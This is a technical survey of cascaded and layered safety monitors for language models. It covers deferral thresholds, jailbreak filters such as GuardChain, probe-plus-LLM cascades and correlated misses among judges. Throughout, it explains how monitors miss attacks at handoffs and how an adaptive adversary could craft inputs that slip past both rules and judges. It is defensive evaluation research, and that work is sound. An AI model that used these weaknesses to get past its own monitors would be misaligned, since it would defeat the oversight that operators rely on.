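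Voting requires every model to run on every input, which loses the computation a cascade saves. It also requires models that succeed on many of the same inputs. Suppose each of three models has correct, certified answers for 50 of 100 inputs. If exactly two models succeed on each of 75 inputs, the vote reaches a certified accuracy of 75%. The networks from the published cascades had almost no such overlap. When the six MNIST networks had equal votes, certified accuracy was 0.01%. Learned weights brought it back to 95.54%, but only by giving 99.6% of the vote to the first network. Networks trained separately on all the data were instead too similar. Voting did not achieve a higher certified accuracy than the best single network in any of these experiments.

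A cascade can also keep its models in order and require them to agree. Its certificate is sound if all the models give the same label and the last model certifies it, because any model that might decide after a small change to the input would then give that label. But this method never certifies an input that the last model could not have certified alone, and it requires running the last model every time.

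The problem does not arise when a single classifier gives all the answers. *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026) applies a cascade of certifiers to one classifier, starting with the one that needs the least computation. Each certifier's proof is about that classifier, so passing a case from one certifier to another cannot make the proof false.

A developer might also accept a guarantee about average error instead of one for each input. *Boosting Barely Robust Learners* (Blum, Montasser and colleagues, 2022) describes a cascade in which each classifier abstains unless it gives the same label to every original input that an attacker could have turned into the one it received. Any answer it gives is therefore the label it would have given the original, so if it rarely errs on ordinary inputs, it will rarely err on altered ones.

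Blum and colleagues' method can start with classifiers that are robust on only a small share of inputs. To raise that share from 10% to 90%, it would train about 30 classifiers in turn, each with an ordinary error rate of at most 0.5% on the inputs left over by the earlier ones. Each classifier's robustness must hold against changes twice as large as the attacker can make. They prove that robustness only to changes as large as the attacker's is not enough in general if the classifiers have it on half of the inputs or fewer.

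### Certifying the route as well as the answer

Another remedy is to analyse the whole sequence of steps at once. *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues, 2024) does this for defences in which a later step depends on the result of an earlier one. It builds on randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes the most common label. If that label leads by a wide enough margin, no small change to the input can alter the result.

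For two steps with noise levels σ₁ and σ₂, the guarantee is the same as for one step with noise level σ, where

1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²

If the steps share the burden equally, each needs about 1.4 times as much noise as a single step would. Lyu and colleagues use the first step to decide which parts of an image matter, so that the second can work with less noise on a masked image. This raised certified accuracy on ImageNet by up to 1.6 percentage points. They also point out that some earlier adaptive defences were unsound because their proofs did not cover the whole process. The cascade's certificate has essentially the same flaw.

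*CertMoE* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem inside language models. A mixture-of-experts model contains many subnetworks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. A small change to the text can therefore change which experts run. Wang and colleagues tested two standard certification methods on three such models, using film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. Attacks broke 33–39% of the certificates, although the methods were set to allow a failure probability of 10%.

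Wang and colleagues' method first checks that a changed input would still use experts from a limited pool, and then certifies the model restricted to that pool. With this check, attacks broke between 0% and 12% of the certificates. The check also roughly doubled the running time and reduced the share of inputs certified, from 94% to 38% on one model. When they required exactly the same experts in a test on another model, the method certified no inputs.

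This evidence is weaker than the proof about cascades, because each dataset supplied only 100 test inputs and one result is hard to reconcile with the claimed guarantee. When Wang and colleagues increased the pool from 12 to 24 of one model's 60 experts, attacks broke 45% of the certificates, more than with no routing check. This should not happen at any pool size if the guarantee is valid and has a 10% failure probability, so some assumption behind the method probably fails in practice.

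### Attacks on the deferral rule alone

The clearest measurement of damage at the handoff comes from a system without certificates. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier et al., 2025) studies a trained rule that sends each case to a model or to one of several experts. The attacks change only the rule's choice, not the answers of the model or the experts, so any loss of accuracy comes from sending cases to the wrong place.

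On the CIFAR-100 images, a general attack reduced accuracy from 72.8% to 17.2%, and an attack that steered cases towards a deliberately weak expert reduced it to 13.4%. Montreuil and colleagues then trained a deferral rule to withstand such attacks. Without an attack, the new rule scored 67.0%, which was 5.8 percentage points lower than the original. It scored 49.8% under the general attack and 64.8% under the one aimed at the weak expert. In an object-detection test, the new rule's standard accuracy score without an attack was only half a point lower than the original's.

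The experts in the CIFAR-100 test were simulated, each with a 94% chance of being right on its assigned categories, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about real reviewers. Montreuil and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, minimising their training loss leads towards the best deferral rule available under attack. This guarantee is weaker than a certificate that any particular case will go to the right expert.

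### What carries over to AI oversight

The argument against the cascade's certificate applies whenever an input can influence which stage decides and the stages would give different answers. Both conditions can hold when an activation probe's score determines whether a second classifier runs, as in the system Cunningham and colleagues built. Even if a developer shows that small changes to an input alter neither the probe's verdict nor the classifier's, the pair may not be robust.

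Suppose a pipeline uses the two-threshold rule from the first section, a harmful request scores just above τ₁, and the language model would flag every slightly altered version of that request. If one of those versions scores below τ₁, the pipeline clears it without running the language model. A guarantee for the pipeline would have to show both that every version scores above τ₁ and that the language model flags them all.

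Certificates combine safely in a strict escalation cascade. If every stage is certified to flag all altered versions of a harmful item, the pipeline will flag them too. The guarantee covers only items that every stage certifies. In a blocking stack, a certificate from one layer is enough.

*Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks* (2023) describes a two-stage malware detector that avoids this restriction. Its first stage has certificates guaranteeing that small changes to a malicious file will not make it look clean, and its second stage only identifies the type of malware. Because the second stage cannot clear a file, the first stage's guarantee is enough. In AI oversight, however, the second stage usually exists to clear false alarms.

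The percentages from the image experiments do not carry over to text or to agents' actions. Mangal and colleagues knew the inner workings of the networks they attacked, and they strictly limited how much each image could change. Text has no equally natural measure of a small change. Wang and colleagues count altered words, but adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, while a paraphrase can replace almost every word and preserve it. Someone seeking help with a cyberattack can rewrite the whole request, and an agent can reach the same harmful result through a different series of actions.

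## Experiments that compare a cascade with its own stages

Researchers can test whether a cascade is worth having by running the whole pipeline and each stage alone on the same items. This is also a large-scale version of the later-stage test, because running the last stage alone shows what it would have done with the items that earlier stages withheld from it. The test items are fixed in advance, so they do not change in response to the defence.

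### GuardChain's stages and test sets

GuardChain, the filter in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, screens prompts for jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a language model ignore its safety training. A pattern filter first checks the prompt for suspicious strings. LightGBM, a classifier built from many small decision trees, then scores the prompt by how often certain words and character sequences occur in it. Under the published rule, if that score is inconclusive (between 0.35 and 0.65), the prompt goes to Mamba-130M, a neural network with about 130 million parameters.

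The GuardChain experiments merged nine public collections of prompts into 43,523 distinct examples, 55% of them malicious. The familiar test mixed all nine collections, with 70% used for training and a random 15%, or 5,924 prompts, set aside for testing. The altered test used the same 5,924 prompts with random changes to their spelling and characters. For the unfamiliar test, training used four collections and testing used the other five, which supplied 3,196 malicious prompts and 100 harmless ones.

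They report the results mainly as F1 scores. F1 combines precision *P* and recall *R* into a single number, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), which is high only if both are high.

| F1 score | Familiar | Altered | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree classifier alone | 0.968 | 0.948 | 0.412 |
| Neural model alone | 0.960 | 0.927 | 0.981 |
| Pattern filter and tree classifier | 0.909 | 0.942 | 0.435 |
| Full cascade | 0.911 | 0.942 | 0.573 |

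The full cascade never beat its better main stage. On unfamiliar prompts it scored far below the neural model that it contained.

### Confident misses on unfamiliar attacks

F1 is a poor measure for the unfamiliar test because 97% of the prompts are malicious. A filter that flagged everything would score 0.985, higher than any system in the table. Recall and the number of false alarms are more informative. So is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of malicious prompts caught and the share of harmless prompts allowed.

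| Unfamiliar test | Attacks caught | Harmless prompts flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging everything | 100% | 100 of 100 | 50% |
| Pattern filter and tree classifier | 27.8% | 3 of 100 | 62% |
| Full cascade | 40.2% | 7 of 100 | 67% |
| Neural model alone | 97.5% | 42 of 100 | 78% |

The neural model raised too many false alarms to be usable as the only filter on ordinary traffic, and the cascade avoided most of them. The exact false-alarm rates are uncertain because they were measured on only 100 harmless prompts, all from one collection. The difference in recall is much more certain because it was measured on 3,196 attacks.

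The developers blame what they call confident miscalibration. The tree classifier gives almost no weight to words that were missing from its training data, so it can classify a new kind of attack as harmless. The developers count 2,307 attacks, or 72.2%, as confident misses that bypassed the escalation band, and report that the neural model recovered 397 "of these". But the neural model cannot have recovered prompts that never reached it. According to the paper's appendix, 2,307 is the number of attacks that the pattern filter and tree classifier missed when they ran without the neural model as a third stage. That total includes attacks that the classifier scored with low confidence. Adding the neural model reduced the misses by 397, to 1,910.

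The number of confident misses must therefore be lower than 2,307, and the published results narrow it to a small range. In each of the 1,910 remaining misses, either the tree classifier cleared the attack without passing it on, or the neural model received the attack and cleared it. The neural model missed only about 80 attacks when it judged all 3,196, so there were between about 1,830 and 1,910 confident misses, or 57–60% of all attacks.

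The same calculation for the later-stage test shows that at most 80 of the cascade's 1,910 misses would have got past the neural model if it had received them. At least 1,830, or about 96%, were therefore handoff failures.

### What the neural model had already seen

That percentage depends on the neural model's recall, which probably benefited from training on the supposedly unfamiliar collections. The developers used one version of the neural model for all three tests and did not state which split of the data they had trained it on. Other models they tested scored much higher on the unfamiliar test after training on the mixture of all nine collections than after training on only the four permitted ones. Gemma-2B, a larger language model, went from 0.795 to 0.997, DeBERTa, a smaller one, from 0.645 to 0.969, and the tree classifier from 0.412 to 0.991. The neural model's score of 0.981 is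 close to the scores of the models trained on all nine. If it did train on the mixture, it had probably seen most of the "unfamiliar" prompts, because a random 70% of the mixture went into training.

The experiment is therefore weak evidence that a neural model detects new attacks that a simpler classifier misses, but better evidence about what happens when a later stage has information that an earlier stage lacks. A developer could easily create this situation by retraining the final model on newly discovered attacks without updating the first filter.

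Handoff failures would still have been common if the last stage had not been trained on the five collections. Gemma-2B, trained only on the four permitted collections, caught 66.5% of the attacks and missed about 1,070. Even if all 1,070 were among the tree classifier's confident misses, Gemma-2B would have caught at least 760 other confident misses. On this more cautious estimate, at least two in five confident misses were handoff failures.

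### Widening the band

Widening GuardChain's escalation band from 0.05 to 0.15 on either side raised F1 on the unfamiliar test from 0.478 to 0.573, and recall from about 31% to 40%. At the wider setting, the cascade passed 20.3% of prompts to the neural model and cost an estimated $3.58 per million prompts, compared with $6.80 for the neural model alone. But it was slower, averaging 43 milliseconds per prompt compared with the neural model's 24, because the tree classifier takes longer on an ordinary processor than the neural model does on a graphics processor.

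An appendix extends the experiment to wider bands on the altered prompts. This is a fairer test of F1, since 55% of the prompts are malicious and flagging everything would score only 0.697. Widening the band from 0.05 to 0.35 on either side increased the share of prompts passed on from 3.6% to 34.4%. Recall, calculated from the published F1 and precision, rose from about 21% to only 49%, even though the widest band covered most of the range of scores. The neural model alone caught 94% of attacks.

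These results look incompatible with the main table, where the tree classifier has an F1 of 0.948 on the same altered test. Most likely, the developers trained the main table's classifier on altered prompts and the appendix's classifier only on unaltered ones, although they describe both as trained on unaltered prompts. If so, a gap in training data can turn a classifier from a good first stage into a very bad one, with little sign of the problem in its confidence.

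A trained deferral rule did not solve the problem either. The developers trained a small model to predict when to send a prompt to the next stage, using the tree classifier's score and five simple features of the text, such as its length. On familiar prompts, this rule sent 1.1% to the next stage and scored 0.980, compared with 0.971 for a fixed band of 0.10. On altered prompts, it sent only 0.4% and scored 0.31, compared with 0.39 for the fixed band. The rule's training data contained only familiar prompts, on which a confident classifier is usually right.

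### Why familiar prompts also suffered

The cascade's lower score on familiar prompts came instead from the pattern filter, which gave a final verdict on 1,051 of the 5,924 prompts (17.7%). Neither of the better stages could correct those verdicts. The tree classifier scored 0.968 alone but 0.909 with the pattern filter in front of it. Adding the neural model raised the score only to 0.911, because just 1.9% of prompts reached it.

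If the tree classifier treated the remaining prompts as it did alone, the fall to 0.909 would require roughly 340 to 410 extra errors, depending on whether they were misses or false alarms. The pattern filter would then have been wrong about a third or more of the prompts it settled. Two other results also suggest that the pattern filter caused the drop. Without the filter, a cascade of the tree classifier and the neural model scored 0.971 on familiar prompts, slightly better than either alone. On altered prompts, the filter settled only about 4.5% of cases because the spelling was disturbed, and adding it lowered the tree classifier's score by just 0.006.

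Most of the extra errors were probably false alarms. On the unfamiliar test, the pattern filter blocked one attack and passed everything else to the next stage, which suggests that it can block a prompt but not clear one. It therefore acts like a layer in a blocking stack, and adding it creates more false alarms. These errors have the same structure as handoff failures, because a weak stage made a final decision about cases that a stronger stage would have judged correctly, but the strict definition of a handoff failure covers only misses.

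GuardChain's developers present its two main models as complementary because they fail on "disjoint inputs", although 23% of the models' errors on familiar prompts coincided. Differences between models can help a cascade only if it sends each prompt to the model more likely to judge it correctly. GuardChain sent about one in fifty familiar prompts to the neural model.

### When nearly everything is passed on

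A fixed band can also fail by passing on too much. In GuardChain's test on toxic comment detection, 8% of the comments were toxic. Because toxic comments were rare, the tree classifier worked best with a threshold of 0.15 instead of 0.5. A band of 0.15 on either side of that threshold runs from 0 to 0.30. No comment can score below 0, so the classifier could not clear any comments, and the cascade sent 99.5% of them to the neural model.

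The neural model was badly suited to the task. Its developers had trained it first on hate speech, toxicity and personal data, and then on jailbreaks. The later training overwrote part of what it had learned, and its F1 on toxicity fell from 0.628 to 0.301. It still caught 89% of toxic comments, but only 18% of its flags were correct. The cascade therefore used the compute of both models and produced many false alarms. A band of 0.05 would have covered 0.10 to 0.20 and passed on only borderline comments.

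The developers report an F1 of 0.797 for this cascade. If the neural model decided almost every case, that score cannot have been calculated the same way as the neural model's 0.301. Some of their toxicity scores average the results for toxic and harmless comments, which may explain the discrepancy. The cascade's processing time was about 75 milliseconds, close to the sum of the two models' separate times.

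### The same failure when both stages have the same training

In *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations*, Mitra, Kushwaha and Bießmann (2026) tested image cascades whose stages, unlike GuardChain's, were trained on the same data. They trained a small and a large classifier on clean pictures from CIFAR-10, and the cascade used the large one whenever the small one's confidence was below 0.7. On clean test pictures, the cascade was right 92.2% of the time, close to the large classifier's 94.1%.

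Mitra and colleagues then added noise to the test pictures. At the mildest level, the large classifier was still 84% accurate and the small one 67%, but the small classifier's confidence had become much less reliable for deciding which pictures to pass on. They estimate that the cascade lost about 19 percentage points of accuracy that the large classifier could have recovered. On the harder CIFAR-100 pictures, severe noise reduced both classifiers to below 10%. Passing on more of those pictures would have helped very little, so the failure was in the stages rather than at the handoff.

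When Mitra and colleagues made CIFAR-10 pictures steadily worse over sequences of 30 frames, accuracy fell to between 80% and 85%. The share of pictures that the small classifier passed on also fell, from 50.5% to between 34% and 39%, although one might expect it to become less confident and pass on more. The cascade's answers also changed less often from one frame to the next. An operator who monitored only the stability of the answers or the length of the next stage's queue would have concluded that the system was working better.

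These results come from small image classifiers and images with ordinary visual damage, so the percentages are weak evidence about language models. But the results make it less likely that GuardChain's confident misses were due only to its uneven training data.

### The Gemini cascade

Google's cascade for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks gave much better results. Kramár and colleagues combined an activation probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The weighted error rate was 2.64% for the chosen probe alone and 2.04% for Flash alone. The cascade had a lower error rate than either when it passed about 8% of prompts to Flash, although an appendix gives the share for the same setting as about 3%.

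The test sets deliberately differed from the training data. They included conversations with several turns, attacks rewritten as stories and prompts of up to about a million tokens, whereas the chosen probe had trained on no very long prompts. Neither monitor was better throughout:

| Error rate | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless security questions flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Attacks in very long prompts missed | 3.0% | 6.1% |
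| Attacks over several turns missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |

This pattern means a cascade can outperform both monitors. Sending every prompt to Flash would lose the probe's advantage on security questions and known jailbreaks, while relying on the probe alone would miss more of the attacks spread over several turns. The probe was also nearly as accurate overall as Flash, so withholding a prompt from Flash usually did little harm. In GuardChain, by contrast, the tree classifier caught 26% of unfamiliar attacks, while the neural model at the next stage caught 97.5%.

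The evidence for the Gemini cascade is still fairly weak. The uncertainty ranges are wide, and Kramár and colleagues drew the published curve by trying different thresholds on the test data, which tends to favour thresholds that happen to do well on that data. They also write that the cascade had a lower miss rate than Flash, but the graph they cite plots only the weighted error. That measure weights false alarms more heavily than misses, so it could fall even if the miss rate rose.

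As the second stage, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave better results than the larger, more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro at every level of spending, even though the cost estimate left out the text that Pro generates while reasoning. Used alone, Pro flagged fewer harmless prompts than Flash but missed more attacks on every attack test set.

### Choosing thresholds under a cost limit

Kramár and colleagues also describe how to find the best cascade for a given budget. Their method starts by sending every prompt to the language model, then step by step lets the probe decide the prompts with the lowest and highest scores. Each step extends the probe's range at whichever end adds less error per language model call saved. The choices at one end don't affect those at the other until the two thresholds meet, so a computer can find the best pair quickly, even for a large dataset.

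The method can count only the errors in its labelled examples. If those examples contain no attacks with very low scores, clearing the lowest-scoring prompts appears to save money at no risk. The method would therefore have allowed GuardChain's confident misses unless its examples had included similar attacks.

Other work supports the general design. *Combining Cost-Constrained Runtime Monitors for AI Safety* (Hua and colleagues, 2025), which Kramár and colleagues cite, also found that a probe can serve as a first stage before a more expensive classifier. Research on overseeing untrusted models finds that combining tiers of monitors and people can work better than any single tier.

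### Judges that help with some errors and not others

The best amount of deferral can also vary between tasks that use the same models. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* tests this with 9,852 examples of five kinds of error in text written by language models. The judges are decision models, which choose between fixed verdicts and return a probability for each, and the most accurate one goes first. The paper compares them with GPT-6 Sol, a general-purpose model that costs far more to run.

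| Type of error | Best single judge | Best cascade | GPT-6 Sol | Share passed on by the first judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicting known facts | 78.9% | 82.2% | 81.6% | 30% |
| Inventing facts | 82.7% | 84.6% | 82.0% | 20% |
| Contradicting or going beyond a supplied source | 82.7% | 84.6% | 82.7% | 20% |
| Contradicting itself | 73.3% | 73.3% | 77.1% | 0% |
| Breaking instructions | 71.1% | 71.8% | 78.9% | 10% |

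For the first three types of error, the best cascades had balanced accuracy 1.9 to 3.3 percentage points higher than their strongest judge, at 1–3% of GPT-6 Sol's cost, so weaker judges can add useful information when the strongest one is unsure. For text that contradicts itself, deferral always lowered accuracy, so the best "cascade" was the first judge alone. For broken instructions, the gain of 0.7 points was too small to distinguish from chance.

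The researchers chose the best of 36 settings on the same examples they used to measure accuracy, which exaggerates the benefit. When they chose the settings on four-fifths of the examples and tested them on the rest, accuracy fell by at most 0.52 points. The gains over the strongest judge remained for the first three types, but the advantage over GPT-6 Sol was no longer statistically clear for any of them.

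The best settings also differed at the second handoff. For invented facts, the second judge sent about half of its cases to the third, but for errors about a supplied source, the best cascade never used its third judge. A developer who tuned one rule on all five types together would therefore use the wrong rule for most of them.

Confidence was less informative for the two types where deferral failed to help. Its AUROC, averaged over the decision models, was 0.64 for broken instructions and 0.70 for self-contradiction, compared with 0.74–0.75 for invented facts and errors about a supplied source. But it was also 0.70 for contradictions of known facts, where the cascade gained most, so the quality of the first judge's confidence cannot fully explain where deferral helps. For deferral to help, the later judges must also be right about the cases they receive.

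Many errors would never have reached a later judge at any reasonable setting. Four of the five decision models made 10–30% of their errors with a confidence of at least 0.9. The fifth, GPT-6 Luna, which was the cascade's first judge for invented facts, made 47% of its errors at that level. GPT-6 Sol, the most accurate judge on three of the five types, made 69% of its errors at that level.

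## Measurements of whether layers miss the same cases

The experiments described so far trace many misses to a stage that did not pass an item on to a more accurate one. Another possible explanation is that some harmful items are hard for every monitor, so the pipeline would miss them however it routed them. To tell which is right, researchers can run every layer on the same items and count how often they miss the same ones.

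### How hard cases make layers fail together

If two layers miss shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of harmful items, the share that both miss is

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two layers' misses, which is 0 if they are independent. The first term is the share of cases both layers would miss if their misses were independent, and the second is the excess over that share. If each layer misses 10% of cases and ρ is 0.4, both miss the same case 1% + 0.4 × 9%, or 4.6%, of the time.

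A correlation can arise even if the layers have nothing in common. Suppose a tenth of harmful items are hard, and each layer misses 55% of them but only 5% of the rest. Each layer then misses 10% overall. If the layers err independently on each kind of item, about 3.3% of items get past both layers instead of 1%, because most joint misses fall on the hard tenth. This gives a ρ of 0.25.

Software engineers met this problem when they tried to make software reliable by having several teams write the same program and taking a majority vote on the outputs. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Most versions were correct on more than 99.9%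 of a million test cases, but two or more failed together on 1,255 cases. If the versions had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have led to about 126 such cases. Some students made the same geometry mistakes, such as forgetting that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees.

Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. Eckhardt and Lee had already shown mathematically that such variation in difficulty is enough to make independently written programs fail together. Littlewood and Miller extended the analysis and argued that deliberately using different development methods might reduce these shared failures.

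Redundancy can still reduce failures when those failures are correlated. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. These shared failures often occurred where the specification was difficult or ambiguous. Yet a majority vote among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

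Engineers call a single weakness that disables several redundant parts a *common-cause failure*. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. The usual measure, the beta factor, is the probability that a cause that disables one part also disables the others. In AI safety, *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues for layers on the grounds that no single technique is safe enough. Layers can make up for one another only if they do not all fail for the same reason.

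### Rules and judges on the same agent actions

Yang measured whether gates that check an AI agent's actions before they run miss the same cases. He used 1,119 proposed actions, 560 of which should be blocked. One layer was a set of 174 rules that search the text of an action for suspicious patterns. The other four were language-model judges: three Claude models from Anthropic and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Every layer checked every action, as in a blocking stack.

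| Pair of layers | Each misses alone | Both would miss if independent | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku and Claude Opus | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 actions) |
| Rules and Claude Opus | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 actions) |

The two judges' misses have a correlation of about 0.43, while the rules' misses are almost uncorrelated with Opus's. Together, the judges let through 29 harmful actions, compared with the roughly six expected from their separate miss rates if their misses were independent.

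The same counts can be used to estimate handoff failures in a cascade, which are more common when the second layer's misses differ from the first's. The rules missed 75 actions that should have been blocked, and Opus caught 68 of them. If Opus received only the actions that the rules flagged, those 68 (91% of the rules' misses) would be handoff failures. If Haiku were the first stage instead, 30 of its 59 misses (51%) would be handoff failures, even though Haiku and Opus are strongly correlated.

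The contrast is sharpest on unfamiliar cases. One of the three collections covered cloud accounts, databases and other areas the rules were not written for. The rules missed 46 of the 87 harmful actions there (52.9%), compared with about 6% in the other two collections. Opus missed only one of those 46. If the rules came first in a cascade, the other 45 would be handoff failures, much like GuardChain's confident misses. But the collection probably makes the judges look better than they are, because it kept only cases where a human annotator agreed with the label a language model had helped to assign.

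### How many independent layers a stack is worth

A joint miss rate is hard to interpret without the separate miss rates, so Yang converts it into a number of equivalent independent layers. If *n* independent layers each missed a share *g* of harmful items, all of them would miss *g*ⁿ. Setting this equal to the observed joint miss rate, *P*, gives

*n* = ln *P* / ln *g*

where *g* is the geometric mean of the layers' actual miss rates. For Haiku and Opus, *P* is 0.052 and *g* is 0.105, so *n* is about 1.3. The two judges provide roughly the protection of one and a third independent layers.

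Under the strict count, which treats a verdict of "review" as a failure to stop the action, pairs of judges are equivalent to 1.22 to 1.44 independent layers. The rules combined with one judge are equivalent to 1.86 to 2.09. A value slightly above 2 means the two layers missed the same cases less often than independence predicts, which can easily happen by chance with so few joint misses.

The measure, *n*, does not always fall to 1 when misses overlap completely. If one layer misses 50% of cases, another misses 5%, and the first also misses everything the second does, *n* is about 1.6. This looks like useful diversity, although the weaker layer adds nothing. Yang therefore reports the lowest possible value for each pair. These minimums were close to 1 in the combined data, but between 1.54 and 1.73 for the rule pairs on the unfamiliar actions, so values of 1.75 to 2.05 there are much weaker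 evidence of diversity than they appear.

An unsafe stack can also have a high value. The measure compares the joint miss rate with the layers' own miss rates, so two very poor layers can still score close to 2. On the unfamiliar actions, rules that missed 53% of cases independently of the judge would let through about half of what the judge missed.

The evidence that rules and judges err independently is weaker than it appears from the combined figures. Yang set criteria for independence before he collected new verdicts from the Claude judges, and the data did not meet them. Within each of the three collections, the uncertainty ranges for rule pairs and judge pairs overlap. He also tested the rules and three judges on 558 risky command-line scripts from another research team, and every layer missed most of them under the strict count. The misses of the rule pairs were only about halfway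 between complete overlap and independence, though those of the judge pairs overlapped more.

None of these tests involved an adaptive adversary. Someone who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them, then look for a version that the judge also misses. Yang warns developers not to treat a value near 2 as protection against such a search.

### What another layer adds

To measure what a layer adds to a stack, Yang counted the harmful actions that all three judges missed in each of the four possible groups of three. Summed over the four groups, the rules caught 86 of these actions under the strict count, and the remaining judge caught 22. When "review" counted as a catch, the rules caught 31 and the remaining judge caught 21.

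A layer can improve without improving the stack. An extra set of rules for cloud services reduced the rule layer's strict miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but caught no action that any group of three judges had missed. On the unfamiliar collection, all four judges had already caught every additional action that the new rules caught. In a cascade that used the rules as its first stage, the new rules would be valuable, because without them the judges would never have received those actions.

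Judges from different companies were not much more independent than judges from the same one. When Yang added a judge from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, its misses overlapped so much with GPT-5.5's that the pair was worth only 1.26 independent layers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found a similar problem with nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people.

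Kohli's measure estimates how many independent votes a panel contains. With *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *r*, it is

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

On the main test *r* was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges at the same correlation would raise this value toward a limit of 1/*r*, or about 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of items, almost exactly the same as its best member alone. Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same individual errors would have reached about 94%. The judges were wrong on 9% of the items on which all nine agreed.

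These were general language tasks rather than safety decisions, and a majority vote differs from a blocking stack. But the result agrees with Yang's finding that a different vendor's model is a poor substitute for a different kind of monitor. *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity*, a 2026 study of monitors for AI systems, adds that monitors tend to converge as they become more competent.

 The monitors in *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (2026) were most diverse where they were too weak to be worth deploying.

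### Seven safeguards, measured three ways

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, argue that researchers often confuse three quantities when they ask whether safeguards fail together:

- *shared vulnerability*: whether the same harmful requests get past two safeguards when a tester adapts the input to each safeguard separately;
- *joint misses*: whether two safeguards both miss exactly the same input;
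- *the assembled miss rate*: the share of requests that get past the whole stack when the tester adapts the input to the stack.

The formula above predicts what a stack will let through only if both miss rates and the correlation are measured on the same inputs. Testing each safeguard separately and correlating the results measures shared vulnerability instead. Two safeguards could both be vulnerable to the same request but miss different wordings of it, with each catching the wording that the other misses.

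Alotaibi and Ahmed measured all three quantities on seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open model. The safeguards included two activation probes, simple text filters and a guard model, which is a language model trained to classify harmful text. They used an automated test to try to get 100 harmful requests past each safeguard, and ran the test three times.

They also ran the test three times on the model with no safeguards. About 74% of requests succeeded, and successes had an average correlation of 0.620 between pairs of runs. This is the *null correlation*, the level that the requests and the test produce by themselves. For the 15 pairs of safeguards that did not include the guard model, the correlation ranged from 0.488 to 0.646. No pair exceeded the null by more than 0.026, and the null varied from 0.564 to 0.658 between pairs of runs, so these correlations don't by themselves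 show that the safeguards share serious weaknesses.

Much of the correlation came from differences between the requests. When Alotaibi and Ahmed adjusted for how often each request succeeded against the unprotected model, the average correlation among those 15 pairs fell by 71%, from 0.585 to 0.171. On Llama 2, which refuses harmful requests much more readily, the same adjustment reduced the correlation by only 34%.

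The 71% is weaker support for the rival explanation than it looks, because five of the six safeguards, all but the guard model, had no clear effect on the test's success rate. If a safeguard blocks almost nothing, a request gets past it whenever the model would have answered anyway, so the difficulty of the request necessarily explains nearly all of the results.

Alotaibi and Ahmed ran every safeguard on the same 800 inputs. The guard model blocked 786, while two other safeguards blocked none. Those two had a correlation of 1.000 only because both were inactive, which could be mistaken for a shared blind spot. Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend including the unprotected model in the comparison because it exposes safeguards that do nothing.

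### When the layers are assembled

Developers who cannot test a whole stack might estimate its miss rate by testing each safeguard separately and counting the requests that got past all of them. For the six safeguards without the guard model, this estimate was 47.3%. When Alotaibi and Ahmed tested the assembled stack, 57.3% of requests got through. The best of the six alone let through 64.7%, so the stack achieved less than half of the estimated improvement. None of the four two-safeguard stacks they tested did better than its stronger member alone.

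They attribute the gap to interactions between the safeguards, but random variation between tests could explain much of it. With a success rate of 74% and a correlation of 0.62, the formula implies that only about 67% of requests would succeed in both of two runs against the unprotected model. Counting only those requests would therefore lower the measured success rate by about seven percentage points, even with no safeguards in place. The gaps for the four two-safeguard stacks were similar, at 6.7 to 8.7 points. The result is therefore weak evidence that the safeguards interfered with one another, though it is a good reason to distrust estimates built from separate tests.

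False alarms are better evidence of interference between safeguards. When each of the seven safeguards was tested alone, the model refused 60 of 100 harmless prompts with at least one of them. With the safeguards combined, it refused 83, including 23 that it had not refused with any single safeguard. Random variation in the search for harmful inputs cannot explain this, because the harmless prompts were fixed and the figures were the same in all three repetitions. Two of the safeguards change what the model receives, so together they can cause refusals that neither causes alone. Tests of single layers cannot reveal such effects, though in this case they were extra refusals rather than missed harm.

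The choice of test also changed which layer looked reliable. In the original test, the guard model let through only 3% of requests and was by far the strongest safeguard. Alotaibi and Ahmed then ran a second kind of test that made about one-thirtieth as many attempts per request. The other safeguards let through fewer requests, as one would expect with fewer attempts, but the guard model let through 19%.

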